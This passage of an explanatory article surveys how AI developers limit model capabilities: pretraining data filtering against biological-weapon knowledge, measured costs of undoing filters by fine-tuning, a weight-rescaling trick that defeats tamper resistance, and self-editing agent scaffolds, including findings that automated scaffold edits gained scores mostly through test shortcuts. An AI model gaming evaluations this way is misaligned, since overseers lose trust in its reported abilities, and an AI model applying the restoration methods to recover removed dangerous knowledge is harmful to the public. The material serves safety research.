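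The provider's control is imperfect because customers can disguise harmful training data. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting such data as an unsolved problem. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than an ordinary API, though less than open weights do.

The control also ends if the provider later publishes the weights. In November 2026, Thinking Machines offered a new model through Tinker with closed weights and planned to publish them a week later, once external safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company may notice obvious problems in a week, but it has little time to learn how customers misuse the model.

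Individuals can afford to fine-tune small open models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single rented graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, using models with up to 8 billion weights. Removing an open model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much more accessible, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

The largest open models are harder to fine-tune. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is almost 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 25 of those processors before any training began. Compression can reduce this, but an organisation with a computing budget can do the work much more easily than a hobbyist. A hosted service removes most of this barrier because the customer doesn't need the hardware. Tinker also uses a method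 called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that this takes a fraction of the computing power that ordinary fine-tuning does. Hosting gives the provider more control over each customer, but it also lets more people fine-tune very large models.

Repeating OpenAI's attempt to make a model as capable as possible would take a budget in the millions, so only companies, governments and other well-funded groups could do it. It would also require expertise, as Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more than a novice would have.

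## Can a capability be left out during pretraining so that restoring it is costly?

Unlearning mostly fails because the model has already learned the subject in pretraining. Data filtering removes the subject from the pretraining data, so anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it rather than uncover what the model already knows. A developer can't filter data a model has already learned from, so the company behind the research assistant would have to pay for a new pretraining run or build on a model whose developer had left out the same field.

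### Filtering documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an attempt to train a language model that knew ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon.

1. **Classify the documents.** A program searches every document for technical terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents pass at once. A small classifier can then read the rest and estimate how likely each one is to cover the unwanted subject.
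2. **Remove the matches.** O'Brien and colleagues dropped everything the blocklist flagged from the main pretraining data, which was 8.4% of the documents. In one version, they used the classifier to rescue harmless documents for the final stage of training.
3. **Pretrain.** They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, and an identical model on the unfiltered data. Each saw 550 billion tokens.
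4. **Measure what is missing and what remains.** They tested the models on the unwanted subject and on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The fourth step is difficult because someone who always picks the longest of the four options on the usual test, WMDP-Bio, gets 46% of questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

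O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted throughout, while the best defenses added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those later defenses. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on harmless material is therefore less likely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

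An attack of ten thousand steps is still short. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. The text could cost far more. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think a good training set could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time.

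Anthropic's test had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so its margin above chance fell by one-third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. It showed no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that no filter could have lowered its score by much. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

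Their work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before using it. The classifier that did best on invented test documents was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents that a cheaper one had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real ones. A filter can also remove too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless.

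### Filtering tokens

Some of this waste comes from removing whole documents. A news story about a drought may contain one sentence on a disease, and the developer must either discard the story or keep the sentence. Models can learn from such fragments, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases on English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to software. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they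 replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared each one's loss on medical text (how badly it predicts the next token) with that of models trained on unfiltered data. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure is presumably partly extrapolated, since the computing used to train their models varied by only two or three orders of magnitude. But other tests also showed a severe drop in skill. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and the token-filtered ones gave far fewer correct answers to patients' questions.

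The model trained with placeholders also learned to decline medical questions more easily. After the same refusal training, it declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the model is before anyone tampers with it, not how much training it would take to restore the knowledge. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, because the model has already learned English and a good deal of biology, and the attacker can train it on purely medical text. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, while the document-filtered model needed only about 1.5 times as many.

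### DETER: training against the missing subject

Filtering removes documents about a subject from the pretraining data, but the model can still learn some of the subject from related text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also interrupts pretraining at regular intervals and uses some of the removed documents to adjust the model's weights so that it becomes worse at predicting them.

If θ is the model's weights and *L* is its usual loss on the removed documents, a suppression step in its plainest form is

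$$\theta_{\text{after}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

The gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training subtracts it to improve the model's predictions, while DETER adds it to make them worse. The step size depends on the current pretraining learning rate, η<sub>t</sub>, multiplied by a chosen strength, *c*. The training algorithms that Glarou and Jaggi use also adjust each step based on earlier ones. Pretraining then resumes from the new weights.

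The main experiments were again on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text and used the most medical twentieth for suppression. They took one suppression step after every 50 pretraining steps, with *c* set to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives how many million tokens this took.

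| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while general text prediction hardly suffered. Biology did suffer somewhat, though less than medicine.

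In absolute terms, the barrier is very low. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. Restoring its medical loss therefore took

$$\frac{2.09 \times 10^{6}}{20.6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

of the tokens used in pretraining. Two million tokens is roughly the text of a few hundred journal articles. After document filtering alone, about fifteen articles would have been enough.

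### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Developers of biological models already filter the training data of public releases. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained to predict DNA sequences instead of words. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, it was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of human viruses and the effects of mutations in them.

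Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how easily fine-tuning could reverse this in the 7-billion-weight version. They fine-tuned it on several species from one genus of human viruses and held back another species from that genus. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 graphics processor, the model predicted the unseen species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. Fine-tuning helped less when the whole genus was unseen. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps improved predictions for an unseen genus by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

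The model's ability to predict the effects of mutations took longer to recover and returned only partly. Wei and colleagues compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. After 2,000 steps and 28.9 processor-hours, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a model trained without filtering. At Maiwald and colleagues' price of $4 per processor-hour, this would cost about $116.

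Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and improved some of its abilities. But there is no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to compare Evo 2 with, so neither experiment shows how much ability the filter removed.

Maiwald and colleagues trained pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that improvement, but they made 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took between 12 and 20 processor-hours and cost at most $79. The cost rose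 with model size, so it might be a real obstacle for a much larger model.

Public databases hold most of the relevant protein sequences, so an attacker doesn't have to pay experts to assemble them. Some people who could find the data may not know how to fine-tune a model, but according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, that obstacle is shrinking because coding agents can help with the work. GovAI concludes that filtering an open biological model's training data slows or deters people who want to misuse the model, but doesn't block them.

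### Why the results differ so much

These studies put the training needed to undo a filter anywhere from a tenth of a million tokens to more than a billion.

| Study | What was missing | Largest model, in weights | What counted as recovery | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge related to biological threats | 6.9 billion | Correct answers on a test | The model resisted for 305 million tokens |
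| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1.03 billion | The unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | The unfiltered model's scores on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | Viruses of animals and plants | 7 billion | Predicting an unseen species as well as harmless DNA | 50 steps |

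Much of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from what each study measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary, abbreviations and stock phrases. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, without extra training on journal articles. A filtered model fine-tuned on journal articles could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss on them while knowing less medicine. To pass a test, a model needs particular facts, and it may have to read a lot of text to come across them.

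How easily a model can infer what was left out also depends on the subject. Related viruses have similar genomes, so a model that has learned several species can predict the genome of another, but the result of one laboratory experiment is much harder to predict from the results of others.

Model size has a less consistent effect. Studies of medicine, proteins and other subjects agree that larger models lose more from filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But studies disagree on whether the lost capability is harder to restore in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with size, while Rathi and Radford found that it fell. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments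 with filtering alone, even the absolute number of tokens needed fell slightly.

Whether a single model resists restoration can also depend on the method of attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports a test on O'Brien and colleagues' models. In each part of the network that controls attention to earlier words, the researchers multiplied one set of weights by a constant and divided another by it. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but it responds differently to training. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions without this change and 69.3% with it. The unfiltered model reached 68.9%. The opposite kind of change slowed the unfiltered model's learning enough to make it look more resistant than the filtered one.

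The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, but that goes further than their evidence, which comes from three short runs of each setup. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54% compared with 60%. The test does show that a slow recovery under one attack doesn't guarantee a slow recovery under another, even when the attacker's extra step takes almost no computing.

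### Looking it up or working it out

People don't need to retrain a filtered model if they can put the missing facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers, and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could supply such a passage.

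A second defense, circuit breaking, helped with this. It is training applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing when a chosen subject comes up. Models with this defense had trouble answering even when given the abstract. None of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper by searching could read it directly, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the model can combine twenty papers and adapt the result to the person's equipment. The research assistant's job is to read papers, so filtering its pretraining data would mostly stop it from providing virology that the user had not already found.

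The same weakness can help a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of the withheld material only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory.

A model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. Thinking Machines thinks this is less likely in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and reagents worked. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. But the company acknowledges that a capable model may reason well enough to reconstruct what its developer left out.

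The biological models provide some evidence of this. General patterns of biology apply to viruses too, so a model can learn something about viruses from non-viral data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between its predictions for viral mutations and those of the original unfiltered model, though only 33% on a separate set of tests. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2's internal activity already contained useful signals about viral mutations, which they could read out with a simple statistical model without changing Evo 2's weights.

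These are cases of related knowledge carrying over, which is easier than deducing an unknown laboratory result. O'Brien and colleagues' models could hardly have attempted such a deduction, since they had not been trained to follow instructions. Filtering has become more effective as models have grown, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few in its prompt.

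### What filtering can leave out

Filtering works best on specialized knowledge that is concentrated in a small share of documents and isn't needed for the model's other work. Knowledge of how to engineer more transmissible viruses fits this description fairly well. An AI research assistant for university biology laboratories could do most of its job without it, although it would be less useful to a virology group.

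Filtering pretraining data works less well on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be offensive, so it can put the behaviour together from ordinary language.

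General skills are the hardest to leave out. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp, a little-used programming language, and kept the model's ability in common languages. A developer could not remove all programming and still sell a research assistant that writes code to check statistics. But much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading code closely, noticing a mistake and writing a program that exploits it. Roland and colleagues also removed cybersecurity papers, which made their model worse at predicting such papers. That doesn't show that a model that programs well would be unable to break into a computer if it hadn't been trained on those papers.

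## Can an agent improve the software it runs on?

Programming is hard to leave out of a general model, and the scaffold around a model is itself a program. An agent that can write and run code may therefore be able to rewrite its own scaffold without changing its weights. If each version programs better than the last, it may also be better at writing the next one. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that changing a scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo than changing a model's weights.

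### From proof to testing

The idea is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment. It tries to maximise its expected future reward:

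$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's state (including its code), *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each step from now (*t*) until the end of the machine's life (*T*), and μ describes how the environment may respond. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting.

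The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore ignore some improvements because it can't prove that they help. In practice, such proofs aren't possible for agents built on language models. A tool for running tests might help one model and confuse another, depending on how their developers trained them.

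Practical systems try a change and measure the result, so they need a way to measure it. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that edited its own problem-solving rules. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Programming benchmarks can now do part of that job automatically.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that improves itself by trial and selection. Each round has five steps:

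1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of earlier versions. It favors those with high scores and few descendants, but every version has some chance.
2. **Find a weakness.** The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. **Change the code.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising versions attempt 200 in total.
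5. **Keep the child.** It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The original agent had only a command line and a crude file editor. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of a subset of SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The agent had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, whereas the original always handled whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them.

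Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to see which parts of the method mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, the gains soon tapered off, so better versions seem to have been better at editing. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a similar system called SICA, in which the best version so far edits the code. "Best" takes account of cost and speed as well as accuracy:

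$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in a run of 15 rounds that cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, with three consecutive versions scoring 44%, 27% and 53%. Some of this variation is chance, but the overall gain is too large for chance to explain. On 50 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will score above 57% or below 43% about a third of the time.

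Both agents at first overwrote whole files to make small edits, and fixing this was one of their early improvements. Newer agents have less to fix. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists one, Live-SWE-agent, that makes its own tools as it works and raised its score on the same benchmark from 70.6% to 75.4%.

### Better parents and better evidence

A version that scores well may still be a poor starting point for further changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this mismatch in earlier systems and proposed judging each agent by how well its descendants perform. Their method counts the tasks that an agent and all its descendants have solved (*n*<sub>s</sub>) and failed (*n*<sub>f</sub>). To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution with the average

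$$\frac{1 + n_s}{2 + n_s + n_f}$$

and picks the agent with the highest draw. Suppose one agent solved 6 of 10 tasks but its descendants solved only 20 of 90. Its average is 27/102, or 0.26. Another agent solved 4 of 10, but its descendants solved 50 of 90, which gives 55/102, or 0.54. The second is usually the better choice despite its lower score. Because the draws are random, agents with few results still get a chance.

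The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents in the same way but gives agents more to learn from. The earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at a time, and that attempt might have failed for a reason peculiar to its task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also let an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent. They ran the Huxley and Mendel methods with the same model, starting scaffold and number of tests.

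| Test | Model | Original scaffold | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, used in the search | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, used in the search | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after a search on Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after a search on Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
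| SWE-bench Verified, with a new model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with a new model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The gains on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, are very large, but on SWE-bench Verified the Mendel agent beat the Huxley agent by only three tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs, so another run might give a different margin.

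### Do the improvements transfer?

The last four rows of the table suggest that useful edits can carry over to new tasks and new models. Zhang and colleagues found the same with the Darwin agent. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The version that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%.

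The same edits can also help one model much more than another. The Darwin agent's final scaffold raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates a model's ability to write useful changes from its ability to benefit from them. A scaffold that a cheap model writes for itself may therefore help a stronger model more than it helps the cheap one.

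All these tests involve repairing or writing code, so they don't show that the edits would help with other work. SICA was also tested separately on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), where it barely improved. It used o3-mini for hard reasoning and averaged 76% across the two tests, while o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. In many runs, SICA just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added to its scaffold interrupted reasoning that the model already did well.

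### Shortcuts and extra attempts

A system that keeps whatever raises its score will also keep tricks that work only on the test. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out how much of the gain comes from such tricks. They took scaffolds that AI systems had edited automatically and disabled every shortcut they could find. They also gave the original scaffold as much computing as the edited one used. This splits the gain into three parts:

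$$\Delta S = \underbrace{S(\hat H) - S(\hat H_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{shortcuts}} + \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computing}} + \underbrace{S(\hat H_{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

*S* is the score, *H*<sub>0</sub> is the original scaffold, and *Ĥ* is the edited one. "Neutral" means without the shortcuts, and "scale" means with the extra computing.

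In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. General improvement accounted for at most the remaining third or so, because Ding and colleagues may have missed some shortcuts. On one mathematics test, the same answer option was correct for 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, and all three editing methods found this pattern. The remainder was larger for several small models on SWE-bench, but two of their edited scaffolds did worse than the originals on new tasks.

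Claude Opus 4.8 edited a weaker model's scaffold in most of these experiments and its own in three. In those three, its gain on the mathematics test came entirely from the shortcut, three-quarters of its gain on a creativity test came from extra computing, and it gained nothing on SWE-bench.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares scaffold editing with the simpler method of trying each task several times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models averaged 67.6% with the original scaffold. Editing it with feedback from the tasks' own tests raised the average to 69.7%. Making five separate attempts and using the tests to pick one that worked raised it to 82.0%. When the researchers edited scaffolds on one group of tasks and tested them on another, the average on the second group stayed at 63.2%.

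The same researchers got much better results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. When they let an agent rewrite its scaffold while playing, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and track where they had been. These games give frequent feedback and leave a lot of room for improvement, whereas a plain command line is already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks the models can solve. The edits were specific to each game, so the results show fast adaptation rather than a generally better agent.

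### Where self-editing stops helping

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on games of increasing difficulty. The model rewrote its own scaffold between rounds and could also rewrite the procedure it used to make those changes. The scores are the percentage of each game completed.

| Game | Original scaffold | After self-editing | Best score by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
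| BabyAI | 42.0 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 15.8 | 40.0 |
| NLE | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |

The largest improvement usually came in the first of five rounds. On Crafter, performance peaked with the fourth version and fell with the fifth. According to Zhou, self-editing needs informative feedback and can't make up for abilities the model lacks. Both problems appeared in NLE, a complex dungeon game, where the model made no progress and so had no rewards it could use to judge which changes helped.

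Zhou also turned off the model's extended reasoning while it played and turned it on while it edited, so extra reasoning during play can't explain the gains. But the model might have made some of the same gains without the edits if reasoning had been on while it played.

If a laboratory let the research assistant edit its own scaffold, the assistant could test a new statistics checker against papers with known errors. Checking a virology protocol still requires laboratory work, so the assistant might learn to write protocols that an automatic judge scores highly, whether or not they work.

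### Has anyone measured the model's limit?

The underlying model limits self-editing because it has to both think of the changes and use them well. Zhang and colleagues call their system inherently limited by the model underneath. To measure that limit, researchers would need to know the score with the best scaffold the model could write. A search gives only a lower bound, because it may stop improving for lack of time, feedback or a good way of choosing edits. On Polyglot, for example, the Huxley agent reached 77.9%, but the Mendel agent reached 93.2% with the same model and the same number of tests, so the Huxley result was below the model's limit and the Mendel result may be too.

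Comparing models gives a rough idea of how much the weights matter. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran the same searches with two models, twelve times each, and tested the resulting agents on tasks the search had not used. Depending on which of the two main search methods was used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 57.4% to between 64.0% and 65.2% on Polyglot, and GPT-4o rose from 22.0% to between 25.7% and 28.4%. The gap between the models hardly changed. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra with its edited scaffold still scored below Claude Opus 4.8 with the unedited one.

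This suggests that a much weaker model won't catch up with a stronger one just by editing its scaffold, at least within the budgets researchers have tried, but it doesn't give developers a number to rely on. These studies measure coding, question answering, creativity and games, and none tests whether an agent can regain a skill its developer deliberately removed.

The limit also applies only to what the model writes for itself. In one of Ding and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold of a model with 0.8 billion weights, for a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The final program never called the small model. Opus had written its knowledge of the tasks into the code, including a list of where to look for 47 kinds of object. A scaffold can therefore contain a skill that the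 model's weights lack, if a more capable system or a person puts it there.

A system that can write and run code can still change after its weights are frozen. Python can express any computable process, including one that trains a new model, although Zhang and colleagues didn't let their agent do that. The limits most likely to hold are those the agent's own code can't change. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers with no network access and no ability to alter the host computer's files. Zhou kept the scoring outside the agent's control. If the research assistant could edit its scaffold, it could write itself a notebook in an afternoon, and probably a browser too, but the notebook would need somewhere to save files and the browser would need a network connection.

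## How does a limited system help to build a more capable successor?

An agent locked in a container can't train a new model, but its developer can use its work outside the container to train one. The new model is a successor, meaning one that an earlier model helped to build. As Ren and colleagues recount, I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines able to design more capable successors might set off an "intelligence explosion". Present models contribute training data, engineering and some research ideas, but they don't build a successor on their own.

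A system can help to build a successor with abilities that it lacks itself. The research assistant knows no virology, but it could write statistics problems for the next version to practise on, repair the training code or suggest a better training method. If the company then pretrained the next version on unfiltered text, that version would learn virology from the text and still benefit from the assistant's help.

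### Filtering many attempts with a checker

Developers are running short of human-written training data. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes the dwindling supply and proposes that coding models learn partly as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero is a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. It needed no human games, because the rules settle who has won. Programming and mathematics offer similar checks, since a computer can run a program's tests or compare an answer with a known one. A developer can therefore make training data like this:

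1. Collect problems with solutions that a computer can check.
2. Have the current model attempt each problem many times.
3. Throw away every attempt that fails the check.
4. Train the successor on the rest.

Suppose the current model has a 20% chance of solving any of the problems each time it tries. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

which is 89% for ten tries. With 1,000 problems, one try at each would give the developer correct solutions to about 200 of them, and ten tries at each would give correct solutions to about 893. An exact checker, which accepts every correct solution and nothing else, keeps the roughly 8,000 failed attempts out of the training data.

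The formula assumes that tries are independent, so a model that has failed nine times is as likely to succeed on the tenth try as it was on the first. In practice, a model that has failed is often less likely to succeed on the next try, because it may lack an idea that the problem requires. The table compares three imaginary models that each solve 20% of the problems on the first try. It gives the share of problems that each has solved at least once.

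| Tries per problem | 20% chance on every problem | 40% chance on half the problems, none on the rest | Certain on a fifth of the problems, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

Real problems vary in difficulty, and for a given average success rate, any such variation lowers the share of problems that repeated tries can be expected to solve. Tries can also affect each other directly if the scaffold shows the model its earlier answers, which may help the model or lead it to repeat a mistake.

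Many checkers aren't exact either. Suppose one wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect solutions. On problems the model solves 20% of the time, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.05} \approx 83\%$$

On problems the system solves 1% of the time, the same calculation gives 17%. The errors are concentrated in the hardest problems, where a successor has the most to learn.

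After training on the accepted solutions, the successor may solve in one try what its predecessor solved once in ten. It may also learn methods that work on problems the predecessor never solved. The developer can then repeat the process with the successor making the attempts. But filtering cannot select a solution that the model has practically no chance of writing. In that case, Li and Liu say, the ability has to come from somewhere else. The method therefore suits mathematics and programming much better than removed knowledge such as virology, where answers also cannot be checked quickly.

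### Learning from other models

When no exact checker exists, a model can grade answers against a list of criteria, and the developer can train the successor to earn high grades. The successor can become more capable than its grader if good answers are easier to recognise than to write. Its ability still depends on the quality of the grades, because training also rewards any bad answer that the model grades highly.

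Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually produces a cheaper copy of the teacher. But the student can exceed the teacher if it is a larger network or learned things in pretraining that the teacher didn't. It can also learn from several teachers, which together may solve more problems than any one of them. Three teachers that each solve 20% of a set of problems together solve 60% if their successes don't overlap, and about 49% if their successes are independent.

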